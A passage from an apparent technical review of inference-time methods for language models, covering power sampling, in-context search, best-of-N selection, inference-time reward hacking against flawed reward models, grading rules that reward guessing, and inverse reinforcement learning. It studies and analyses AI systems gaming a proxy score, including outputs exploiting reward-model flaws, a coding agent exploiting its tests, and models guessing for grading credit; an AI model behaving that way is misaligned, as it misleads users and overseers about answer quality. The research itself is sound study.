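Suppose the toy model has guessed 4 and the sampler regenerates the whole trace. If the new trace is the plan that leads to 4, the ratio is about 6 and the sampler always accepts. It accepts the reverse move, from the plan to the guess of 4, only 16% of the time. With enough steps, the shares settle at those in the last column of the table.

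Ten steps may not be enough, however. If the sampler is equally likely to cut at each of the toy model's four positions, it restarts from the beginning in a quarter of the steps, and only 16% of those restarts produce a plan. After ten steps, about 66% of the chains that began with a guess have never generated a plan. Ji and colleagues note more generally that a short chain inherits the bias of low-temperature sampling. This is the same error as in the anchoring model.

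The problem can be worse in long texts. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a few early choices, such as the proof strategy, determine much of a trace. If such a choice comes at token 10 of 1,000, a random cut falls early enough to change it only 1% of the time. Their sampler cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. When they regenerated text from such places, 63% of the answers were distinct, compared with 47% at places where uncertainty rose least.

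### Gains and failures

Karan and Du tested their sampler with small models on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column gives the results for the same base models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
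|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics without any training. But low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra tokens, accounts for about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. The full sampler generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single ordinary answer. Voting is also a strong alternative. Ji and colleagues report that a vote over 16 attempts scored 78.9% on MATH500 with the same model. With the more general Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0% and Karan and Du's sampler scored 70.6%.

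Ji and colleagues replaced the Markov chain with a direct estimate of the correction factor. Their method tries up to eight candidate continuations at each decision and samples eight possible futures for each. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it cut the time per MATH500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes and scored slightly higher, at 75.8%.

The gains are less certain on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's sampler on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On MATH-500 it raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The improvement was smaller than in Karan and Du's experiments partly because Zhang and colleagues compared it with samples drawn at a fairly low temperature. On AIME there was no consistent gain:

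| Model and exam | Most probable token each time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1%. Repetition may be a side effect of the power distribution, since repeated text is easy to predict and therefore probable.

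Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's first choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from which tokens the trained model chose. At least one of 16 ordinary attempts by the base model was correct on 30% of the problems, but its probabilities did not single out the correct attempts.

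Zhou and colleagues did find gains on the 2026 exam, where Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 3.2% with ordinary sampling to 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with random cuts and 10.3% with their own sampler. The two studies used different exams, output limits and baselines, so they do not directly contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that some failures come from sampling chains that stop too early, which more steps or better cuts would fix. But if the base model assigns a higher probability to a wrong trace than to a correct one, a perfect sampler will select the wrong trace more reliably.

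### Learning from failed attempts

Within one trace, a reasoning model can try an approach, notice a mistake and try again, using information that would be lost between independent attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) models this process as approximate inference. The base model supplies the initial probability of each reasoning step. After each failed attempt, the model reflects and marks one step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts.

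Their main result is that the benefit of reflection depends on how early in the trace it locates the error. In a problem with 20 steps, two equally likely options at each, and only one correct path, independent sampling succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). If the model always identifies its first wrong step and never repeats it, each failure settles at least one step, so the model fails at most 20 times. Ruling out a wrong first step removes 524,288 possible traces at once, while ruling out a wrong last step removes one. If reflection finds errors in the first half only once none are left in the second half, the first step still has a 50% chance of being correct after a thousand failures.

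Wolf and colleagues prove that even imperfect reflection keeps the number of attempts manageable if the model finds the first error with reasonable probability once it has made the same mistake several times. If reflection marks errors a few steps late, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the delay. Reinforcing steps that seem correct is riskier than ruling out steps that seem wrong, because reinforcing a wrong step always lowers the chance of success.

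The theory also assumes that the base model gives every correct step some minimum probability, and that the model does not return to a path it has rejected. Real models often return to rejected paths, and Wolf and colleagues found that these loops caused many failures. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a related finding that performance falls by nearly 20% when models start with a poor approach, and that they seldom recover from it.

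Wolf and colleagues' experiments only partly test the theory. In one, a small model asked to find a single planted error in arithmetic often identified the right step but sometimes chose a later one. In another, the researchers stopped a reasoning model at various points on AIME problems and measured how often it went on to succeed. This success rate generally rose during traces that ended correctly, but that is weak evidence for the theory, because the rate has to be high by the end of a successful trace however the model got there. The effects of self-corrections are more informative. Most corrections changed the success rate very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal.

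### Learned shortcuts

Each token in a trace comes from one pass through a network with fixed weights. Researchers call this amortised inference. Training uses a lot of computation once to learn a general mapping from questions to answers, and each later question then needs very little. *Everything Is Prediction* contrasts amortised inference with methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo that solve each problem afresh. The amortisation gap is the extra error from using one learned mapping for every problem.

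A simple example shows why sampling doesn't close the gap. Suppose a medical test is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has an 80% chance of being ill if half of the people tested have the disease, but only a 31% chance if one in ten do. Now suppose a small network can store only one answer for "positive test", and nine tenths of its training questions were about the common disease. Its best single answer is 75%, which is 5 points too low for the common disease and 44 points too high for the rare one. Drawing a thousand samples from the network would estimate that 75% very precisely but wouldn't make it more accurate for the rare disease. Writing out the calculation for the rare disease would correct the answer, if the network can do each step.

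Dasgupta and colleagues applied this idea to people in *A theory of learning to infer* (2020). They proposed that the mind learns shortcuts that are accurate for common questions and less accurate for unusual ones. Such shortcuts can be hard to distinguish from explicit calculation. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that a network trained across many tasks can reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model of the mind explains.

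Researchers have measured the amortisation gap in simpler systems. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) examined networks that infer a few hidden values from an image. Amortisation caused nearly half of the inference error on handwritten digits and more than half on harder images, and a larger network reduced this part of the error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) divides the error of another kind of amortised network into three parts, caused by imperfect optimisation, limited training data and the network's design. More data reduces the second part, and a more flexible design reduces the third. All three arise during design and training, so sampling more answers cannot reduce them.

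*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, describes a continuum between mapping input to output in a single step and refining an answer repeatedly. A reasoning model falls between the two because it takes many steps but uses the same learned shortcuts in each. Longer reasoning can correct a poor initial answer, but an error in those shortcuts may recur throughout the trace.

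### Whether models spend computation sensibly

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, used their Variable Attribution Task to test whether language models are resource-rational. A model receives the results of several trials, each listing which variables were on and whether an outcome occurred, along with the logical rule, such as "both must be on". It must then find the two variables that determine the outcome. The 3,000 problems covered ten rules and 3 to 16 variables.

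A model can test the possible pairs one at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that does not fit. How much elimination helps depends on the rule. With ten variables there are 45 pairs. If five variables are on and the outcome occurs, the rule "both must be on" leaves 10 pairs, while "exactly one must be on" leaves 25. Elimination also requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs.

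Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek and Qwen models and used another language model to classify the strategy in each trace. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and used elimination more often as the number grew. They used elimination less for "exactly one" rules, and the Qwen models hardly used it for those rules. The reasoning models were almost always right under every rule, while the versions without reasoning training became less accurate on "exactly one" rules as variables were added.

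Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation, but the evidence seems weaker than that. They did not measure how much computation each strategy would have needed on the same problem, so they cannot show that the models chose the better one. Their best statistical model of strategy choice had a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (0 means that the predictors do not help, and 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of possible pairs accounted for nearly all of it. The classifier agreed with human labels on only 86 of 100 sampled traces. Traces also grew longer with more variables and trials, but this would happen with any procedure that writes down its checks. Hu and colleagues suggest that trace length may reflect limits on how well the models keep track of information, rather than a deliberate use of resources.

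Developers can also train a model to economise. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that rewards each trace with

log P(correct answer | question, trace) − log P(correct answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

where γ is the price of a token. This is a version of Lieder and Griffiths's expected utility minus the cost of computation. If γ is 0.001, a trace that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth up to 1,386 tokens, but one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth only 95. Models trained this way wrote shorter traces for easier problems. The designers have to choose the price, however, and a model that learned to stop early under a high price may go on doing so even when a user would gladly pay for more.

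Effort settings give users some control over how much a model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight recent models and found that effort acted more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that models adjust to the task. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of such tasks on a software engineering benchmark rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

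Some of this extra computation could be reasonable, because a model's first answer may be wrong and a user who asks for high effort may want more careful checking. But a resource-rational reasoner would use the most computation where it is most likely to help, and Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right effort from a task's description. Starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after a failed check solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. This strategy requires a reliable way to check the answer.

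## Theory of search against an imperfect score

Many tasks have no perfect checker, so developers choose among a model's attempts with a proxy score, such as a reward model's rating. The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, generates N candidate answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. Unlike majority voting, this works for essays and proofs, where no two attempts are the same. But the result depends on how accurate the score is for the highest-scoring candidates, and a score that is accurate on average may be badly wrong for those candidates.

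### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) points out that best-of-N suffers from what economists call the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of an item at auction, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to pay too much. Similarly, the more candidates best-of-N has to choose from, the more likely the reward model is to greatly overrate at least one of them.

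If all the candidates are equally good and their scores have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the candidate with the highest score is overrated on average by about 10 points with 4 candidates, 18 with 16 and 23 with 64. This does no harm, because any other choice would be just as good. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 64 candidates is overrated by about 17 points but is also about 17 points better than average. Search against an imperfect score becomes harmful only if the very highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse than those with slightly lower scores.

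### A score that fails at the top

Suppose a reward model ranks answers from 0 to 1, with the ranks u spread uniformly. For the lowest 95% of answers, the true value equals u. The top 5% are worthless answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

The chance that all N candidates rank below u is u^N, so the winner's rank has the probability density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the true value over this density gives

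expected true value = ∫ u × N × u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 0.95 = N / (N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1)

The first factor is the winner's average rank, which rises towards 1 as candidates are added. The second factor comes from the flaw and falls towards 0.

| Candidates | Average rank of the winner | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
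| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The ranks improve steadily as candidates are added, but the true value peaks at four candidates. If a better reward model reduced the share of answers affected by the flaw from 5% to 1%, the best number of candidates would rise only to about 10, and the expected true value with 64 candidates would be 0.51.

An ordinary test of the reward model would probably not reveal the problem, because the model scores the better of two random answers higher about 90% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whether or Where?* that standard measures of reward models generally miss such problems because they average over all answers. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking.

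### When more candidates help

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In the example it is four candidates. Their Theorem 1 describes how the true reward can change as a selection method favours high scores more strongly. It makes the following assumptions:

- The scores have been converted to ranks, spread uniformly between 0 and 1.
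- A stronger setting shifts probability towards higher ranks in a regular way, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always increases with rank. Going from 4 to 16 candidates, for example, multiplies the density at rank u by 4u¹².
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting also increases with rank. For best-of-N this rate is 1/N + log u.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

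The theorem concludes that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once.

As stated, this is too broad. Suppose that answers are correct if they rank in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 60% of the time with one candidate, 39% with three, 95% with 50 and 37% with 1,000, so its accuracy turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold. The best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the curve of average true value against proxy rank. If the second curve turns at most once, the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe are the only ones possible:

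| Average true value as proxy rank rises | Expected true value as candidates are added | Khalaf and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | Never falls | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Never rises | Never rises | Immediate decline |

In the two middle cases, the decline can start so early that there is no initial improvement. For instance, if true value peaks at a low rank, even choosing between two candidates makes the result worse.

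Hacking is only one of the four cases in the theorem that Khalaf and colleagues titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". If the average true value never falls as rank rises, extra candidates never lower the expected result, even if the score is very noisy.

### Which errors are dangerous

The reliability of the top of the ranking depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, half are bad, with a true value of 0, and the reward model adds a random error to each. A very high score could come from a good answer with a large error or from a bad answer with a slightly larger one. The table shows the probability that an answer is good, given its score, for three error distributions. Large errors are least common under the normal distribution, more common under the Laplace, and most common under the Cauchy.

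| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

A bad answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score. With normal errors, that extra error becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With Cauchy errors, an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes hold more generally when true values are bounded and the errors are independent of them. As the number of candidates grows, best-of-N keeps improving, levels off, or returns to the quality of a random answer.

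Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be worse than choosing at random if the scoring errors are larger for bad answers. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Bad answers then produce nearly all the extreme scores, and an answer that scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad as good.

Gui and colleagues also examined 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average, and all six involved the same programming benchmark. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, adding candidates did harm from the start, and accuracy fell by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. (These models graded finished programs, which is a different situation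 from a coding agent that exploits its tests.)

Failures were therefore rare in this sample, but 32 answers can't reveal a flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of the ranking. Such a flaw would change the winner in about 3% of searches with 32 candidates and in nearly two thirds of searches with 1,000.

The input a developer gives a reward model can also affect whether accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. Gui and colleagues tested one reward model on 500 mathematics problems with up to 256 candidates. When they gave it both the question and the answer, they found no clear decline in accuracy. When they gave it only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. Removing the question but keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the missing question alone does not explain the drop.

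### A limit on every selection method

A better way of selecting answers cannot fully make up for an inaccurate reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit for all methods that draw answers from a model and consult a reward model. The limit depends on two quantities. One is ε², the mean squared difference between the proxy score and the true reward over the model's ordinary answers. The other measures coverage, or how readily the model produces the answers that a better model would give:

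C = average, over the better model's answers, of (probability under the better model / probability under the base model)

A high C means poor coverage. If the better model always gives one particular answer and the base model gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues show that for any selection method, however many candidates it draws, there is a task on which it falls short of the better model by at least

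¼ × √(C × ε²)

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is 100 and ε is 0.04. The limit is then 0.1. The overall error of 0.04 could come entirely from an error of 0.4 on the 1% of answers that matter most. Drawing those answers again would not help, because the reward model would give them the same wrong scores. This is a worst-case result, and on many tasks the errors will affect less important answers.

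Best-of-N has a further weakness. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that once N is large enough for the coverage, its shortfall is at most about

C / N + √N × ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the model becomes more likely to produce a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as before, so it can favour rare answers that the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues construct tasks where best-of-N falls short by about √N × ε, even though coverage is good. The best N balances the two terms, but it depends on C and ε, which differ from prompt to prompt and are usually unknown.

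Even with the best N, best-of-N can gain less from a more accurate reward model than an optimal method would. In the worst case, reducing ε to an eighth reduces best-of-N's shortfall only to a quarter, while an optimal method's shortfall would fall to an eighth. But when answers are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues expect best-of-N with a well-chosen N to be nearly optimal.

### Stopping early or selecting cautiously

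One remedy is to find the hacking threshold and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the scores to ranks, and calculates where the expected true reward stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but is more likely to pick one with a higher score. In one test, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

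Gui and colleagues similarly used half of their labelled data to decide whether to limit the number of candidates, and the other half to test that decision. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across the 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six where the top-ranked candidates were worse than average. Both methods need true rewards for a sample of answers, and neither can guarantee what will happen with more candidates than its sample contains.

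Huang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't get worse without limit as N grows. It is pessimistic about high scores that come from rare answers. Each answer has a weight of

(score − λ) / β, or zero if this is negative

where β controls the degree of caution and the method chooses λ so that the weights average 1. The method then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

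Suppose 1% of a model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0.5. Best-of-N returns a high-scoring answer 63% of the time with 100 candidates and almost always with 1,000. The pessimistic method returns one about half the time if β is 0.01 and only 6% of the time if β is 0.1, and drawing more candidates does not change these figures. The pessimistic method therefore limits the damage if those answers score high because of a flaw in the scoring, but when β is large it also misses most of the benefit if they really are better.

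With the ideal β, the pessimistic method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. But the ideal β is ε / √C, so finding it requires knowing the same unknown quantities as finding the best N. Choosing β badly is less risky than choosing N badly, because for any fixed β, performance will not fall below a certain level as N grows.

The experimental gains were modest. Huang and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-3-Mini up to 8,192 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single attempt, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest, best-of-N was 13.1% more accurate than a single attempt and the pessimistic method was 12.4% more accurate. Many of the differences in their tests were not statistically significant, even though they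 reported the pessimistic method at its best β.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N by measuring errors differently. Doubling every score increases the squared error but does not change which candidate wins. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so counting how often they order a pair wrongly may be more natural. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate, or how often its answer is better than an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. By this measure, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and the earlier pessimistic method can be much worse.

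Too many candidates can still lower performance under this measure. In the example with the 5% flaw, the win rate rises from 50% with one candidate to 66% with four, then falls to 6% with 64. Sriraman and Block therefore penalize answers that are unlikely under the original model, and prove that performance does not decay as the number of candidates grows if the developer chooses the right penalty strength.

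A more selective approach penalises only the answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual. Their method, which they call caution, subtracts the prediction error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward model's score. They trained the network on GSM8K and tested it on that benchmark and two others. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates and, after the arrow, at 512:

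| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. On the two benchmarks the network was not trained on, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. This suggests that the reward model ranked answers poorly there, so these results provide little evidence of how caution would work with a good one. The method does not need true rewards, but it needs typical answers to train on and a suitable weight for the penalty. It also assumes that unusual answers are more likely to be overrated than to be original and correct.

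### When grading rewards guessing

Training also optimises a score, and a badly designed score can teach a model to make errors that better selection at answer time would not prevent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common grading methods encourage models to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

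Consider a test of 100 questions with four options each. Two models know the answers to 60 questions and have no idea about the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. Anyone who trained or chose models by this score would favour the one that makes 30 errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

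A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses c points, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The penalty that makes a model answer only when its confidence is above t is therefore c = t / (1 − t). This is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that would set the threshold at two thirds. In the test above, a penalty of 1 point would leave the cautious model with 60 points and reduce the guesser to 40.

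Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions so one model can adapt to different penalties. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with a fixed penalty builds in a single threshold, so developers generally have to retrain the model or switch to another if the consequences of errors change.

The right incentive is not enough if the model misjudges its chances of being correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, which awards 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. Models also respond imperfectly to stated thresholds. In an earlier test described in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. Large models in that test abstained more often as the threshold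 rose, but not at the points the rule required.

The argument about grading explains why a model might guess when it lacks an answer, but not why it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues trace part of this missing knowledge to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such one-off facts with recurring patterns like grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable in this way.

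OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also states that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. The paper shows that guessing is the best strategy under common grading rules, but it does not measure how much of current models' guessing comes from those rules.

Two examples from Kalai and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can fix some errors but not others. Asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. More reasoning would not have supplied the date, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. That incentive may help explain why the model that Zhao and colleagues tested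 without a search tool abstained less often as it reasoned longer.

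## Can behaviour reveal whether the limit or the goal is at fault?

Someone who sees only a model's answers has to work out both what the model was aiming at and how well it could pursue that aim. AI researchers first studied this problem in people, because a machine that learns what people want by watching them has to allow for their mistakes. Inferring goals from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning.

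### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and the planner turns the reward function into behaviour. All of the agent's skill, biases and limits belong to the planner. An observer sees only the policy, which is the action the agent takes in each situation.

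Suppose that a user believes 8,633 is prime and a model agrees. At least five pairs fit this behaviour:

| What the model wants | How it pursues this |
|---|---|
| To give the correct answer | It stops testing divisors too early |
| To agree with the user | Perfectly |
| To disagree with the user | It always picks the worst action for its own goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule that produces this answer |
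| To give exactly the answers that it does give | Perfectly |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more situations would not help.

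Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward does not change what an agent prefers. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another, so an observer who knows that the agent plans perfectly can tell them apart by watching it in enough environments. But if a machine tries to help the agent without assuming anything about how the agent plans, then whatever the machine does, there is a reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

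### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that this does not pick out the right pair:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few instructions and yields the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
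2. A programmer can build the last two pairs in the table by adding a few instructions to the policy. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions. A perverse planner with the opposite goal is therefore about as simple as the true pair.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable contains information that the policy lacks, because it specifies which choices are mistakes. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for chocolate. The policy includes this behaviour but does not classify it as a bias.

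The last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. An explanation can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as physical laws and starting conditions may be the shortest description of a long series of events. If people do pursue goals with a limited planner, the true pair of planner and goal could be the simplest, with the artificial pairs slightly longer. But this objection does not affect the third step. A program that searches for the lowest score is about as short as one that searches for the highest, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a planner that seeks the highest score on a goal from one that seeks the lowest score on the opposite goal.

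### Assumptions about how agents err

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what other people want.

One approach is to specify possible biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. But the specified biases may be the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into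 the night.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a perverse planner with the opposite goals would also be consistent across tasks. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's goals in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

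They tested these methods on 12 simulated agents that moved around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways, and half also chose their actions with some randomness. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum:

| What the observer assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
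|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| The planner is unknown, but some goals are known | 89.5% |
| The planner is unknown, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The planner is unknown, with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The method with neither extra assumption predicted behaviour best. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that assumed near-optimality. Yet the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, instead of 88.5%. Predicting an agent's actions accurately is therefore weak evidence of understanding its goal.

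The assumptions may not have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, for several simulated biases, small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. This result depends on the model of behaviour meeting certain conditions.

Looking inside the agent may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%, because Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. Both programs call in this hand, but reading them would reveal opposite goals if the variables mean what their names suggest. A reasoning trace offers similar evidence if it describes what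 actually determines the answer.

### A noisy choice between two options

A common assumption about errors is that agents choose better options more often, but with some randomness. For two options, the probability of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the agent values the first option and β is its precision. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the option it values more.

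If an agent chooses the first option 70% of the time, βΔ is the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. All of the following agents would make that choice equally often:

| Precision β | Value difference Δ | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 10 | A careless agent with a strong preference |
| 0.85 | 1 | An agent between these extremes |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | A careful agent that is nearly indifferent |
| −0.85 | −1 | A perverse agent that prefers the second option |

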